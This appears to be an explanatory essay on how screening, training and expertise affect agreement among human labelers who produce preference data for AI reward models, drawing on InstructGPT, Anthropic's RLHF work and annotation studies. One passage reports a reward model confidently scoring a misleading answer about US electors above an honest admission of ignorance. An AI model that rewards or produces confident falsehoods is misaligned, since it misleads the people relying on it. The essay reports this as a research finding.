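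Finally, OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers, but the 72.6% and 77.3% figures measure how often labelers agreed with each other. In the 2019 summary project, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, and the unscreened group could have done the same.

The two figures are therefore weak evidence that screening added little to overall agreement among people from these vendors. They don't show whether screening improved the labels. OpenAI could have tested that by having both groups rank the same responses under the same instructions and comparing each group's rankings with the researchers'.

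### Predicting the choices of other labelers

OpenAI also tested how much its reward model depended on which labelers supplied the training data. Researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out, using three training runs each time. The models predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices made by held-out labelers, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) of those made by labelers in their training groups.

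The 2.8-point loss is small, because the reward models still predicted a new labeler's choices almost as often as labelers on the main team agreed with each other (72.6% of the time). Most of what the models learned was therefore shared across labelers rather than specific to a few.

This could be because OpenAI had taught them one standard, because it had selected people who already held similar standards, or because most people prefer the same responses. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. A bias that all five groups shared, such as a preference for longer responses, would also carry over from four groups to the fifth without lowering accuracy.

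Unscreened labelers also preferred InstructGPT, but this is a weaker check because two people can prefer the same model overall and still disagree about many responses. If each of two labelers preferred InstructGPT on a random 85% of prompts, they would disagree on about a quarter of them.

### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic collected its labels through open-ended conversations. A labeler asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn, and chose one to continue with. For a separate dataset on harmful behavior, labelers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful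 as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

Anthropic's researchers started with workers in the United States who held a "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers had produced around 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They also hired people on Upwork after similarly light checks, which gave them a core group of about 30.

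Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of responses. They did not test this directly, but they had labelers review each other's conversations and considered using the scores people earned as reviewers to estimate how well they held conversations. The scores agreed poorly with the researchers' own opinions of the conversations. Because the scores were noisy, this is only weak evidence against the guess.

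Anthropic gave labelers basic instructions, linked to a longer page with worked examples for the helpfulness task, and discussed difficult cases with the core group on Slack. The longer page told labelers to check facts and to be very suspicious of web links, because the model often invented them. Bai and colleagues report that labelers still often preferred responses containing links that did not work. The researchers had not expected labelers to do much fact-checking, and they did not routinely tell labelers when a particular choice was wrong.

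The researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time. They called this agreement rate poor compared with similar projects, but suspected the sample was unrepresentative because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

### Why Anthropic accepted 63%

The usual quality checks did not suit open-ended conversations. Labelers chose their own topics, and as their conversations grew more sophisticated, the better response became harder to identify. Labelers who often raised difficult subjects therefore tended to get lower agreement scores. If Anthropic had selected labelers by agreement, it could have lost some of the most useful ones and encouraged the rest to ask easy questions. Anthropic also updated its models often, so a labeler's score could change because the responses had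 changed.

The reward model's accuracy also suggests that the labels contained a useful signal. On a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the intended response 86% of the time, while another research team had reported an average human score of 75%. On the sample of 320, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. This can happen when many of the labelers' errors are random.

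Some of the labelers' errors may have been shared, though. The reward model's three most confident mistakes on the separate set were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a thorough but misleading response above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the reward model scored an answer claiming that there are 270 electors in total far above an admission of ignorance. (There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.) Labelers who rewarded confident detail without checking it could have taught the model this preference. But Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on model-written text, so the unfamiliar style may also have contributed to the mistake.

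### Why the companies' rates cannot be ranked

Anthropic's 63% is agreement between labelers and researchers, so comparing it with OpenAI's 72.6% does not show that OpenAI's labelers were more reliable. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this comparison, but it treats the 63% as agreement among Anthropic's labelers and gives OpenAI's figure as 76%, which matches neither of the InstructGPT groups.

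The difference matters because labelers with a shared standard of their own, like those in the 2019 summary project, could have agreed with each other far more than 63% of the time. If labelers and researchers instead shared one standard and differed only through random errors, labelers would have agreed with each other only about 57% of the time. (This estimate borrows the 73% agreement between OpenAI's researchers in 2020 as a rough guide to how consistent researchers are.)

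The wording of the question can also change agreement by several points. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers asked labelers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and also collected a single overall preference on responses from the same stage of the project. Labelers agreed more with each other and with the researchers when the two questions were separate.

| Project | People compared | Question | Agreement |
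|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, main team | Two labelers | Ranking by overall quality | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened group | Two labelers | Ranking by overall quality | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Researcher and labeler | More helpful and honest, or more harmful | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two labelers | Overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two labelers | Helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two labelers | Safety only | 66.53% |

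The companies also filtered their data differently. Anthropic removed comparisons in which the labeler had expressed the weakest available preference, which probably made the remaining ones easier to agree on. OpenAI let labelers mark ties but excluded them when training the reward model. Because the labelers, prompts, models and rules also differed, the table can't show whether OpenAI's heavier screening and training produced better labels.

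### Screening on Mechanical Turk

Screening made a much larger difference in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, where many more applicants were careless. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people in the United States to evaluate summaries. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks on the platform, with an approval rate of at least 99%.

In the first step, applicants studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on all six qualities, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. The last summary included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. The researchers admitted applicants who passed the check and made few or no mistakes.

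In the second step, labelers spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries on how well each captured the important information, and everyone who finished passed.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 100% |
| Passed the attention check | 138 | 69% |
| Passed the first step | 26 | 13% |
| Started the second step | 19 | 9.5% |
| Finished the second step | 12 | 6% |

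Much of the benefit came from removing people who weren't reading. In the first step, dropping those who failed the attention check raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. This may help explain why OpenAI's test had no visible effect on agreement. If OpenAI's vendors had already removed most careless workers, there were fewer left to screen out.

Zhang and colleagues then gave their 12 successful applicants a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries. Eight finished it within a week and reached an alpha of 0.534. Other workers on the platform reached only 0.080 on the same task. The difference can't be attributed to screening alone, because the successful applicants had also received training and practice in the earlier steps. Carelessness doesn't fully explain it either, because alpha hardly changed when the researchers kept only outside workers who had spent enough time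 reading and completed at least three items.

The second step tested persistence more than judgment. One labeler passed it despite submitting many answers faster than most people could read the article, and agreed poorly with the others. Removing that labeler raised the group's alpha on the step from 0.396 to 0.454.

High agreement among the labelers did not show that they were right. On 50 randomly chosen questions from the final task, the correlation between their typical scores and those of experts was 0.03, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the labelers' rankings could have been fairly similar to the experts' or largely the reverse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct judgments and may need an additional check for correctness.

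GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores (interval 0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' scores were not too erratic to match. The screened labelers' scores did correlate significantly with those of workers recruited through CloudResearch, a separate service that supplies vetted labelers, which suggests that these two groups shared a standard that the experts did not.

In one example, the reference summary included a remark that chief executives rarely avoid speaking to the press. The full candidate summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked whether the reference contained all the information in the candidate, the experts gave a typical score of 1 out of 5, while the screened labelers and the CloudResearch workers both gave it a 5.

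## Experiments that changed the instructions or the training

OpenAI and Anthropic each changed several things at once, so their projects don't isolate the effect of training. An experiment can isolate it better by giving different people different instructions for the same items, or by testing people before and after practice. The experiments in this section come from neighboring tasks, such as spotting hate speech and grading essays. The more closely a task resembles choosing between two AI responses, the more its results apply to preference labeling.

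### Recording opinions or applying a standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labeling. In descriptive labeling, people give their own views, and their disagreement counts as information. In prescriptive labeling, everyone applies one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

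In a prescriptive project, low agreement shows that labelers have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the organizers can fix either problem. In a descriptive project, low agreement may only show that people hold different views, which can't be distinguished from carelessness using the labels alone. A descriptive project also needs many labelers per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

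Prescriptive labeling requires somebody to choose the standard, and that person may overlook minority views. No guidelines cover every case, so labelers still sometimes rely on personal judgment. But writing the standard down at least lets others criticize it.

Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets that neither record a range of views nor apply one view consistently. Some preference data fits this description, though OpenAI's 2020 summarization project was clearly prescriptive. Anthropic let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, as a descriptive project would, but then trained its reward model to give each response a single score, which can't show where labelers disagreed about helpfulness.

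### Three sets of instructions for the same tweets

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The researchers chose difficult tweets, on which three earlier labelers had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
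|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Ignore your personal feelings; follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points (p < 0.001). A change in the mix of labels doesn't explain the increase, because the agreement rates and kappas imply that each group put roughly a fifth of its labels in the less common class.

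The control group is the most informative part of the design. Its members had a definition of hate speech and the same question as the prescriptive group, but they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same tweets. Even with a short definition, they apparently relied on their personal views. Only the prescriptive group was told to ignore its feelings, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of that request from the effect of the guidelines, but one sentence probably didn't produce most of the 20-point gain.

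The results also limit how far men and women could have differed. Each group of 20 contains 190 pairs of people, of which 100 pair a man with a woman. Even if all the men in the prescriptive group gave identical labels and all the women did too, the 6.3% disagreement observed means that men and women could have split on at most 12% of the tweets. In the descriptive group, the same calculation allows a split on up to half of them. Detailed guidelines therefore left much less room for gender to affect the labels, whatever its effect had been without them.

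Röttger and colleagues measured agreement, not whether labelers had applied the guidelines correctly.

The task is quite similar to deciding whether either response breaks a safety rule, which is one kind of preference label. It is less similar to judging helpfulness, where guidelines have to cover trade-offs between good qualities. OpenAI's 2020 instructions ranked such qualities, but seven labelers still split four to three over the summaries of the wedding-dress post. Written guidelines alone would probably raise agreement by less than 20 points on comparisons like this.

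### Brief training in spotting machine-written text

People in the prescriptive group had guidelines to consult but no practice or feedback. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested short forms of practice and feedback. People on Mechanical Turk read five passages and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, and the machine-written ones came from GPT-3, then a state-of-the-art model. The researchers knew the source of each passage, so they could measure accuracy directly.

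Without training, people were right 49.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The researchers then recruited new people and gave them one of three kinds of training:

- **Instructions** told people to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- **Examples** gave people three practice passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
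- **Comparison** used the same practice passages and explanations, but paired each passage with one from the other source, and people guessed which of the two was machine-written.

Each condition had 390 people, 130 for each type of text. The last three columns below are averages across the three types. Half the passages were human-written, so an unbiased judge would have answered "human" about half the time.

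| Training | Accuracy | Answered "human" | Said they were sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only training with examples improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single type of text. The gain amounts to one extra correct answer in every 20 judgments. Confidence rose much more than accuracy did. Agreement stayed very low in every condition, with alpha never above 0.11. Clark and colleagues recruited the trained groups after the untrained one instead of assigning people at random, so small differences between the groups could also reflect who took part.

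Training did change what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their answers. Among untrained people, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. After training with examples, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content. Training also made people more willing to believe a machine could have written a passage. Many untrained people had assumed that machines make grammatical mistakes or can't write about human feelings. One of them thought a person had written a GPT-3 story because its pirate wanted to be home with his wife and son.

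Accuracy hardly changed because correcting these mistaken ideas didn't give people a reliable clue to use instead. Passages were cut off soon after 100 words, and GPT-3 wrote fluently enough that most of them may have contained few clues. Untrained people judging text from GPT-2, an older and weaker model, were right 58% of the time, more often than any trained group judging GPT-3 text. The training was also very short. People can learn from three examples that content matters, but probably not how to check it well.

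This experiment is weak evidence of how much training could improve preference labels, because identifying who wrote a passage is a different task from judging its quality. A labeler who can't identify the author may still easily see that an answer addresses only half the question. The change in what evaluators paid attention to is more relevant, since preference labelers can also judge by surface features, and a few examples with explanations may be enough to make them look at content. Clark and colleagues recommend such examples for anyone who must use brief crowdsourced evaluations.

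### What three weeks of practice changed

Labelers may also improve just by doing the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people in Poland as they looked for manipulation in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. The researchers counted five psychologists and five communication experts as experts, and five teachers, five parents and five adolescents as non-experts.

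The labelers all had a training session on social influence before starting. Each person then labeled 30 dialogues in one week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again from scratch in the final week. For each dialogue, they chose from a list of 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described in their own words what the manipulator intended, how the target reacted and what the consequences might be. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer questions but avoided discussing particular dialogues, so the labelers practiced with almost no correction.

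| Measure | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on techniques, everyone (alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement on techniques, experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement on techniques, non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Consequences named per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences named per dialogue, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Certainty, on a five-point scale | 3.67 | 3.92 |

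People became faster and more confident, but the small rise in overall agreement was not statistically significant. Agreement rose more among experts than among non-experts. Experts also named more intentions, reactions and consequences the second time, while non-experts named about as many as before. Both groups' descriptions tended to become broader and more detailed, especially the experts'. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that practice mainly increased agreement among people who already knew the subject. That is plausible, but there were only ten experts, and their agreement rose by only about 0.02.

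The researchers also used the labels to teach language models to recognize the techniques. On a measure of overlap between its labels and the correct ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with 30 examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the repeat round. A smaller model, trained directly on the labels, improved from 0.268 to 0.275.

The same 25 people produced the "correct" labels for this test between the two rounds. If they had settled into shared habits after the first week, labels from the repeat round would match the test better even if those habits were wrong. The repeat round's advantage also became negligible when the researchers accepted any technique that two of the five labelers had marked, instead of requiring three.

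The study had no known right answers and no comparison group, so it can't show that people's judgments became more accurate. Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge the lack of reference labels and suggest adding tasks with objective answers. The labelers reported greater competence on a questionnaire about recognizing manipulation, but rated their performance lower than before on a workload questionnaire. The researchers see this as a normal stage of learning, in which people become more aware of their mistakes.

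Preference labelers also read AI-written text and make difficult judgments for weeks at a time, so the working conditions are similar. But learning definitions matters much more for choosing among 20 named techniques than for choosing the better of two responses. The rise in certainty matters for projects that record how sure labelers are, because a labeler's "fairly sure" may mean something different by the third week.

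### Practice against expert scores

Research on workplace performance ratings has tested training with correction for decades. The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared idea of what good and bad performance look like. A typical session has four steps:

1. The trainer defines each quality that raters will score, such as leadership, and describes behavior that would earn a high, middling or low score.
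2. Raters watch a recorded employee and score each quality on their own.
3. The group compares its scores and discusses the differences.
4. The trainer gives the scores that experts had agreed on beforehand and explains the reasons for them.

Raters then score new recordings, and researchers measure how closely their scores match the experts'. OpenAI took much the same approach in 2020 when it gave labelers feedback showing the researchers' choices with explanations.

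In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the results of earlier experiments on frame-of-reference training and three other methods: warning raters about common errors, familiarizing them with the qualities to be scored, and teaching them to observe behavior more carefully. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. A training session can take less than an hour, so either improvement would make it worthwhile.

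The size of the effect depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater ranks people correctly on each quality, regardless of whether the scores are too high or too low overall. This is encouraging for preference labeling, which also depends on correct ranking.

Frame-of-reference training combines explanation, practice and feedback, and not all of them may be necessary. *Rater training* (2017), an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts separately. It argues that weak control groups in earlier studies made it too easy for training to appear effective. Practice with feedback made raters more accurate. Teaching raters about the standard increased agreement but did not improve accuracy. A labeling project that tracked only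 agreement could therefore credit the teaching for better labels when the improvement came from practice.

All these accuracy figures measure closeness to expert scores, so they are only valid if the experts are right. Experts can often justify a leadership score by pointing to specific behavior, but when the task is to compare two chatbot responses, the "expert" choice may just be the developer's preference.

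### Steadier raters who still differ in severity

Scoring essays is closer to judging AI responses, because graders read a text and weigh several qualities. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied eight experienced and eight new graders of essays for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping selections from 60 essays before and after training, on content, rhetorical control and language. Because the selections overlapped, a statistical model could adjust for essay quality and estimate how severe each grader was and how consistently each applied their own standard.

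Before training, the new graders were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made most graders more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each grader's scores predictable than at making different graders give the same score. Eckes, a researcher in language testing, cites other studies that also found differences in severity after training, including one in which the differences persisted within groups of raters for three years.

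Constant differences in severity between labelers don't affect preference labels, because they shift the scores of both responses equally. Training that makes each labeler more consistent without changing their severity could therefore improve preference labels more than essay scores.

However, severity about one particular fault does not cancel out. Suppose response A contains a small factual error but is more complete than response B, and two labelers agree that the completeness is worth 1 point. One takes off 0.5 for the error and prefers A, while the other takes off 1.5 and prefers B. Both could be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree. To bring them into agreement, training would have to teach them how much a factual error should count.

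Some people need little training to grade consistently. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored responses from a language test. Their severity and consistency met the usual standard for such tests in the first session, before they were trained or saw the scoring guide. They had seen example responses, which may have been enough for people with their background. Training still increased agreement. For labelers with relevant experience, a good set of examples may provide much of the benefit of a longer course.

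### When the examples teach the wrong lesson

Examples in the instructions can also give workers a shared bias. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language models, following instructions that included sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions followed the same simple wording pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all three sample questions began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test set.

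The wording might just have suited the task. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with or without examples.

| Task and common pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Working out who or what a text refers to: "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Without examples, the students also used about twice as many different patterns. Ten students are too few for precise estimates, but the results fit what the researchers saw in the datasets. Models learned the bias too. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models scored an average of 56 on test questions with the same pattern and 42 on the rest.

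Writing questions is the task in this section least like preference labeling, because a writer can copy an example's wording, whereas a preference labeler only picks one of two existing responses. But labelers can still draw the wrong lesson from examples. If the preferred response is the longer one in eight of ten worked examples, they may conclude that the developer wants longer responses. OpenAI may have caused a similar problem with an explicit rule when it told InstructGPT's labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty.

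This objection applies to any training that uses a fixed set of examples, including frame-of-reference training. It is a reason to choose examples carefully, not to avoid them. A developer can check beforehand whether the winning responses in its examples are usually longer, more cautious or more heavily formatted than the losing ones. Adding more examples of the same kind won't necessarily help. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern even more often than the instructions did, and those datasets tended to have more examples.

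Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker different random examples from a large and varied pool. This would also help developers find bias in preference labels. If one set of examples happened to favor long responses, only the labelers who saw it would learn to favor them, and the developer could find the bias by comparing those labelers with the others. That comparison is impossible when everyone has learned from the same examples.

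## Experts compared with general labelers

An hour of training can teach a labeler to check a translation for omissions, but it can't teach skills that take years to learn, such as reading Chinese. For tasks that require such skills, a developer has to find people who already have them. But experts usually differ from general labelers in other ways too, such as how much practice they have had and how carefully they work, so better labels from experts don't prove that their knowledge caused the improvement.

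### Professional translators

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, rescored news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They took ten sets of translations from Chinese to English and ten from English to German. Each group of ten included two or three sets by human translators. WMT had already collected scores from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, its labelers were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human-written English version instead of the Chinese original. For English to German, they were researchers and translators.

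Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors. The penalty was usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and it was 25 for a passage too garbled to analyze. For Chinese–English, the resulting ranking correlated negatively with WMT's. WMT had ranked one human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten, ahead of every machine translation.

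Both the labelers and the method had changed, so this result can't show which mattered. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on a simpler scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. Both groups saw the source text and the rest of the document. The table gives the ranks of six of the ten Chinese–English translations.

| Translation | WMT, 0–100 | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marking errors |
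|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two groups of professionals used different methods but produced almost the same ranking, so most of the change in ranking came from who was judging. Across all ten translations, the rank correlation between crowd workers and professionals on the 0–6 scale was only 0.33.

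For English–German, though, the same correlation was 0.94. The crowd workers got the order nearly right, even though their average scores all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Expertise may matter more for Chinese–English because it is the harder pair, with more errors even in the human translations. The professionals' scores for the Chinese–English machines also spanned only 0.14 points, so anyone could have struggled to rank them. The professionals' advantage is clearer in their scores for the human translations, which were at least 0.26 above the best machine's.

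Even on the shared scale, the two groups differed in more than expertise. Professionals gave each passage three scores and crowd workers gave it one. Each English–German professional also had far more practice, scoring about 7,000 passages compared with about 50 for the average crowd worker.

Expertise doesn't fully explain the rankings of one English–German translation, which a linguist wrote by paraphrasing another human translation as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it third and crowd workers fifth, but WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues attribute its low rank to crowd workers' preference for literal translations, which are easier to check. Crowd workers may have that preference, but WMT's raters probably knew more about translation and still ranked it lower. Chance may have affected WMT's ranking, which was based on less than one usable score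 for every two passages.

These rankings average thousands of judgments. On single passages, the professionals' two methods had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.5, which means that, ignoring ties, they would put two passages in the same order about 75% of the time. Experts can therefore rank systems very reliably but judge single items much less reliably, and a preference label records only a judgment of a single item.

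### English teachers and short stories

Judging a short story takes less specialist knowledge. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked three English teachers and several groups of Mechanical Turk workers to score stories of up to 150 words. Reddit users wrote half the stories, and GPT-2 wrote the other half from the same prompts. The workers were in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 90%. The teachers and workers used the same interface and 1-to-5 scale.

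In each cell below, the first number is the average score for human stories and the second is for GPT-2's.

| Labelers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story at a time | 4.00 / 3.94 | 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37 / 3.42 |
| Workers, both kinds together | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

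Workers who saw one kind of story at a time barely distinguished GPT-2's stories from human ones. Karpinska and colleagues had new workers score the human stories on two more days, and on one of those days the gap in relevance scores shrank to 0.02 points. The teachers also scored the two kinds of story separately, a week apart, but found large gaps in everything except grammar.

When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gaps between their ratings of the two grew to about two-thirds the size of the teachers' gaps. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous in their ratings. Preference labelers already see responses together, so they get this benefit without expertise. But two responses from the same modern chatbot usually differ far less than a GPT-2 story and a human one, so seeing them together may not help as much.

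Despite their advantage, the teachers did not consistently agree with one another more than the workers did. On human stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, compared with 0.14 and 0.27 for the workers in the table's first row. On GPT-2's stories, the teachers reached 0.54 for relevance, compared with 0.10 for the workers. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, and the teachers said relevance was the easiest quality to judge in them. They found coherence the hardest because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant.

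Many workers barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and one prolific worker had a median of 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story and 87 on one by GPT-2. The workers' averages were higher, at 135 and 92 seconds, but are misleading because workers often accepted several tasks, waited, and then submitted them together.

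On one of the three days, removing the fast workers raised the coherence score of human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, so carelessness may explain most of the difference in coherence scores that day. The relevance score rose only from 3.71 to 3.74.

### Where experts disagree

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on office work, OpenAI recruited professionals to compare deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The project's experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had to pass an interview, training and a quiz. Graders did not know whether a person or a model had done the work, though they could sometimes guess from its style. A comparison took over an hour on average.

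The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Guessing would produce at least 50%. InstructGPT's main team of contractors agreed at a similar rate, 72.6%. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much to rank the two groups, but the graders still disagreed despite long experience and an hour's work on each comparison.

Agreement was highest when the model was weak. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. Part of the higher agreement is due to chance. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's only 12.5% of the time, and two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 78% of comparisons, ignoring ties. As a model's win rate approaches 50%, chance agreement falls toward 50%. Experts should therefore look less reliable when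 they grade newer models, even if their judgment stays the same.

Physicians disagree about AI responses too. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, they decided whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would split two physicians on about 35% of cases, and chance-corrected agreement was roughly 0.36. Agreement between physicians was lower in HealthBench's own analysis, at 55% to 75%, probably because that analysis gives the rarer "not met" decisions as much weight as the "met" ones.

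The disagreement didn't come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians were no less likely to disagree when judging cases in their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, so they could have missed an effect.

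A separate panel of physicians had sorted many of the prompts by kind of uncertainty:

| Prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often than usual when medical knowledge was uncertain, but about twice as often when the prompt left something out. A developer could avoid some of that disagreement by adding the missing information, which would be cheaper than finding better doctors. Most of the disagreement would remain, because these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation. The rest may depend on how a particular response fits a particular criterion, or on physicians' inconsistency from one moment to the next.

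Experts in other fields also tend to split on broad questions of quality. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by AI models and agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers and usually all gave the same answer. They disagreed completely only on a few questions, including whether a sample was large enough and whether the findings applied to African populations.

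Labelers can agree much more often when the questions are narrower. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI models on professional tasks, divided the work into pass/fail criteria, and human labelers agreed on 99.8% of verdicts by GDPval's measure. The tasks were different from GDPval's, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the criteria. Near-perfect agreement also doesn't show that the criteria covered everything a professional would care about.

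### Hiring specialists

AI companies have increasingly paid for specialist judgment. OpenAI didn't require knowledge of a particular subject when it hired InstructGPT's labelers. Physicians have since reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Business Insider reported in 2026 on software engineers who compared code for Anthropic as contractors, and NVIDIA has used specialists to label an open preference dataset.

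These accounts don't show that specialists have replaced general labelers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, doesn't say how many of the workers who select preferred responses are specialists. OpenAI's figure is the number of responses reviewed, so it doesn't measure how consistent the reviews were or how much they improved its models.

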